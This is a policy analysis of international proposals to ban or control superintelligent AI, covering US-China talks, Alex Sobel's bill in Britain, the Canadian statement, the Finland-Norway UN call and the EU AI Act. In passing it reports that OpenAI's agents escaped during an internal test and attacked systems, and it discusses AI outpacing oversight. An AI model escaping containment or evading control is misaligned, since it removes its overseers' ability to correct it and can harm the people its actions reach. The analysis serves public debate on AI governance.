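| Training | No announced limit | No new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP without an exception |
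| Testing | An expected exchange of methods | Official permission for medium-sized runs |
| Incidents | A channel for alerting each other | Officials could halt a dangerous run |
| Chips | No joint rule; China objects to American controls | A shared register of large clusters |
| Inspections | None announced | American and Chinese inspectors on site |

The incident channel might still be useful to a future treaty. If OpenAI's next runaway agents attacked a Chinese company, a quick warning could keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an American attack. Over time, honest warnings might also give each side some reason to trust the other. But a government can choose which accidents to report and keep quiet about a project it is hiding.

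Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Bessent said much the same when he told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" because its own models were the best defence against Chinese ones. This approach works for testing and incident warnings, which require the leader to give up very little, but not for a limit on training. Under such a limit, the United States would have to give up the chance to extend its lead, and China would have to believe that it had done so.

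A change in either government's position would probably show up first in talks about chips and inspections. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If their "guardrails" cover only how armies and companies use AI, a ban will be no closer. An agreement to let each other's experts examine even one large training run would be a much bigger change, since neither country could keep to a ban for long without knowing what the other was training.

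## Where Britain, Canada and other governments stand

Legislators in Britain and Canada have asked for a ban on superintelligence, but neither government is known to have agreed. Both governments want people to keep control of AI, a weaker demand than a ban. Only two of the texts below would prohibit superintelligence, though news reports often mention the texts together.

| Text | Who supports it | What it would do about superintelligence |
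|---|---|---|
| Alex Sobel's bill | More than 70 MPs and peers, in a letter | Ban it in Britain and seek a treaty |
| ControlAI's wider British campaign | More than 125 MPs and peers | Regulate the most powerful AI |
| Canadian statement | MPs and senators from several parties | Ban it by treaty, with checks |
| Andy Burnham's four "guardrails" | The British government | Require human control of AI |
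| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 leaders, including Canada's prime minister | Require testing and explore a new institution |

### The bill in Parliament

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. The government had already decided against it. Figueiredo reported that day in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that ministers were instead "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

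The letter from MPs and peers is dated 11 September, so they were asking Burnham to reverse a decision. According to Stan, they included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party members. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing". The signatories cover most of the political spectrum but make up only about one in twenty MPs and peers.

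In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel wrote that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians who see superintelligence as a security threat and support "binding regulations on the most powerful AI". This larger number doesn't measure support for a ban, since someone could hold both views and still vote against one.

Sobel has pursued ordinary regulation too. He chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which in September called for an AI bill and a single regulator. According to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*, the committee wanted to prohibit uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights. A superintelligence put to other uses could still be legal under such a ban. Sobel also proposed a "kill switch" for dangerous AI systems, but Mondaq reports that the government rejected that idea as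 well.

Private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains. The government controls most of the Commons timetable. Private members' bills normally have priority on only 13 Fridays in a session, and bills from MPs who won a ballot come ahead of Ten Minute Rule bills.

Even a bill that reaches the floor is easy to stop. Opponents can keep talking until the sitting ends at 2.30pm, and supporters can force a vote only if at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate. Sobel's letter had just over 70 signatories, some of them peers, who cannot vote in the Commons, so the signatories alone could not have forced a vote. Once time has run out, a single MP can block a bill by calling "object".

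The outcome of the second reading of Sobel's bill, due on 13 November, is unclear from news coverage. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber. If that is right, MPs had not properly debated the bill six days earlier, most likely because they never reached it.

Lake, a Welsh MP from Plaid Cymru, planned to use the 19 November debate to ask the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence" and regulate the most powerful systems. Such debates let backbenchers pressure ministers but do not change the law.

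Sobel accepts that his bill may not produce an international agreement by itself, but he wants it to make the government confront the danger. It may have helped do that, though the hacking incidents of 2026 would have put AI on ministers' agenda anyway.

### The British government's position

In January 2026, Lord Hunt asked Keir Starmer's government what plans it had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who replied, offered none. She said that existing regulators should deal with most AI where people use it, and that Britain's safety depended partly on "being competitive in an AI-enabled world" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

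Three days earlier, she had told Hunt that people were still debating what superintelligence meant and whether anyone could achieve it (Parallel Parliament). By October, ministers sounded much less doubtful. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister in Burnham's cabinet, spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of superintelligence" and called for machines that leave people in charge (LBC, *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*). He may have been using "superintelligence" loosely, as Trump does. Still, the government had stopped stressing its doubts about superintelligence but had moved no closer to a ban.

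Burnham described the danger in stronger terms to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he read from a letter giving the AI Security Institute's tentative view that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

His answer is an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", built on four guardrails. 10 Downing Street lists them:

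- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham has not said what should happen to a company that cannot meet the first guardrail. Until his government answers that, no one can tell whether the compact would restrict development or only describe how developers should behave.

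Narayan fears superintelligence but still opposes a ban. Asked about human extinction a few days after Burnham's appearance, he said he was "incredibly worried about it". LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* quotes him as adding that Britain could reduce the risks in the long run only "if you build this stuff here, shaped by our values". Building AI in Britain would make the country less dependent on foreign companies, but it would not help with a system that nobody could control, because that system would not have to respect its builders' values.

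The government's announced narrower measures are mostly defensive. Burnham told MPs that a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have involved AI tools. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend security rules to data centres and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The latest Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. These measures could limit the damage from an AI attack, but they would not stop a company from training a more capable model.

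A broader British AI law may be some way off. Mondaq does not expect the next King's Speech, which sets out the government's bills for a new session, before late 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* gives the dates of the Manchester G20 summit as 27–28 November 2027. Burnham could therefore be asking other leaders to accept rules that Britain had not yet made law. Ministers could act sooner, though, by introducing a bill mid-session.

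### The Canadian statement

In June 2026 a group of Canadian MPs and senators signed a statement by ControlAI asking Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. The signatories described the danger of extinction as comparable to that of nuclear war, and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed their request.

The signatories included members of the governing Liberal Party, Conservatives, an independent MP and at least seven senators. Two of the Liberals, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, are former cabinet ministers. Martin Champoux signed for all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs only in Quebec, so the Bloc's support is a party position. The Liberals and Conservatives signed as individuals.

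This text was easier to support than Sobel's bill. It asks the government to negotiate, so nobody in Canada would have to stop work until other countries had agreed to a treaty. Its supporters also did not have to decide which training runs or AI abilities would be illegal. Their support shows that a treaty has backing in several parties, but some supporters might object to the details of an actual law.

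Prime Minister Mark Carney's best-known position is much milder. In September he signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which does not ask for a prohibition. His signature shows only that he was willing to support testing and international standards. It was not a reply to the legislators, and his government may have answered them separately.

### What leaders asked for at the United Nations

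On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and agree on common standards. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

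Crossing a threshold in the American bill would trigger legal restrictions, whereas this proposal would only have governments meet. They might then agree to stop the company's training run, but the call does not commit them to do so. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also notes that the leaders did not specify any thresholds and that the call is not binding.

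Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That might encourage supporters of a ban. Governments created the agency in 1957, 11 years before they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, and its inspectors later checked compliance with that treaty. An AI agency could likewise begin with modest duties and later enforce a prohibition. But governments would have to negotiate the prohibition separately, so the agency could also spend decades publishing standards.

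The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included Finland's president and prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 20 countries, though any country could still join. Britain's absence probably does not reflect disagreement with the call's content, since Burnham's guardrails closely resemble it.

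UN Secretary-General António Guterres had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats five days earlier. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported that he welcomed the proposed institution. In his speech to leaders the next day, he asked for "responsible pacing". Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) reported that Stubb and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, pressed for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

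None of these leaders is reported to have called for a ban on superintelligence. More than 190 countries are represented at the General Assembly, so a smaller one may have done so without attracting much attention. Probably no large country did, because the campaigners would have had good reason to publicise it.

Aguirre's own proposal was more complicated than the ban in his institute's 2025 petition. He wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". A government that disliked Sobel's bill might find strict licensing easier to accept, even if the effect was much the same.

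### The European Union and other governments

Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the EU's parliament or its 27 member governments, only eight of which were represented among the first signatories. The EU's settled position is its AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and regulates the most capable general-purpose models. The Act does not prohibit superintelligence, so a developer could legally build it if it met the duties to assess and reduce risk that apply to those models.

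France has more to lose from a ban than most of its neighbours. It is home to Mistral, and in February 2025 Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI. He could support tighter controls at the UN without putting the company or the investment at risk, but a pause on advanced AI might threaten both.

India was not on the September list either. In its November 2025 guidelines, the government relied mainly on existing laws and saw no immediate need for a separate AI act. Support for a ban therefore seems unlikely, although the guidelines predate the break-ins of 2026.

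Two Gulf states, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, signed through their foreign ministers. Saudi Arabia and Qatar were not among the first signatories. The Emirates wants to host some of the world's largest AI data centres, so it has a commercial reason to prefer safety rules over a halt.

In June 2024 Pope Francis asked G7 leaders to work towards prohibiting one use of AI, lethal autonomous weapons. A papal adviser signed the October 2025 statement supporting a ban on superintelligence, but that signature did not make the ban Vatican policy.

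Poorer countries may care as much about access to AI as about its dangers. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries". A treaty that let the United States and China decide who could train advanced models might widen that gap. Poorer countries would have more reason to support a ban if it guaranteed them the use of existing models and a say in any later decision to lift it.

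### What countries without frontier developers could do

These countries could probably put pressure on AI companies most quickly through their markets. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU could enforce its own laws now. He thinks prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible behaviour.

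The AI Act gives the EU some of this power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same threshold as in the American bill. The Commission can make a developer withdraw such a model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, so only a company with a turnover of about €33 billion or more could be fined €1 billion.

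A company shut out of Europe would lose customers but might still continue the most dangerous work. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, and a company might keep a new model in California and never sell it in Europe. The United States might also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

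The Netherlands could apply stronger pressure by withholding ASML's chip-making machines. It has kept the best ones out of China since 2019, with American encouragement. Using this pressure against American companies would be much harder, because ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego and Washington could cut off that essential part. Existing chips would also keep running, so a shortage of new ones would slow developers only gradually.

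Countries that host data centres could demand to know what companies do in them. In July 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a site in northern Norway with 100,000 Nvidia chips, enough for a very large training run. Norway could let companies run finished models there but require permission for training. However, the United States and China had about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 count, so a company that disliked the conditions could probably train its models in its own country.

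Britain can also offer expertise. Its AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by January 2026 and coordinates an international network for measuring advanced AI. But much of this work depends on AI companies' cooperation. According to Mondaq, Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing before its release. A law requiring such tests would strengthen Britain's position, though a company might respond by delaying its British launch.

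Smaller countries have sometimes helped to ban a weapon before armies adopted it. Sweden began campaigning against lasers designed to blind soldiers in the 1980s, and governments agreed to prohibit them in 1995. The United States and China both eventually joined. They gave up little, because blinding lasers were not very important to either army and the ban let them keep lasers for other purposes. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is less encouraging. Countries without nuclear weapons wrote and adopted it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

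Like blinding laser weapons, superintelligence could be banned before anyone has it, but governments expect it to bring the kind of power that nuclear weapons do. An early treaty among smaller countries might make companies and scientists more reluctant to build superintelligence, though it probably wouldn't restrain a government that thought it could win the race.

Those countries would also have to choose where to negotiate. As chair of the G20, Britain can set the agenda and propose a text, but members normally adopt leaders' declarations by consensus. Trump will still be president when the leaders meet in Manchester, so a ban negotiated there would need his agreement. Canada has avoided this kind of obstacle before. In October 1996, frustrated by slow talks on land mines, its foreign minister invited willing governments to return to Ottawa and sign a ban by the end of the following year.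 They signed it 14 months later, without waiting for the major powers that never joined.

A similar group could draft a treaty on superintelligence and leave it open for the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, to join, although a ban that bound only some countries might not last. The group could also test the inspections first. In 2009 British and Norwegian officials practised verifying the dismantling of a nuclear warhead, using a mock weapon and with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state. In a similar exercise at a data centre, one team could hide a forbidden training run among ordinary work while another tried to find it. The United States and China could use the results even if they only wanted to verify a slowdown.
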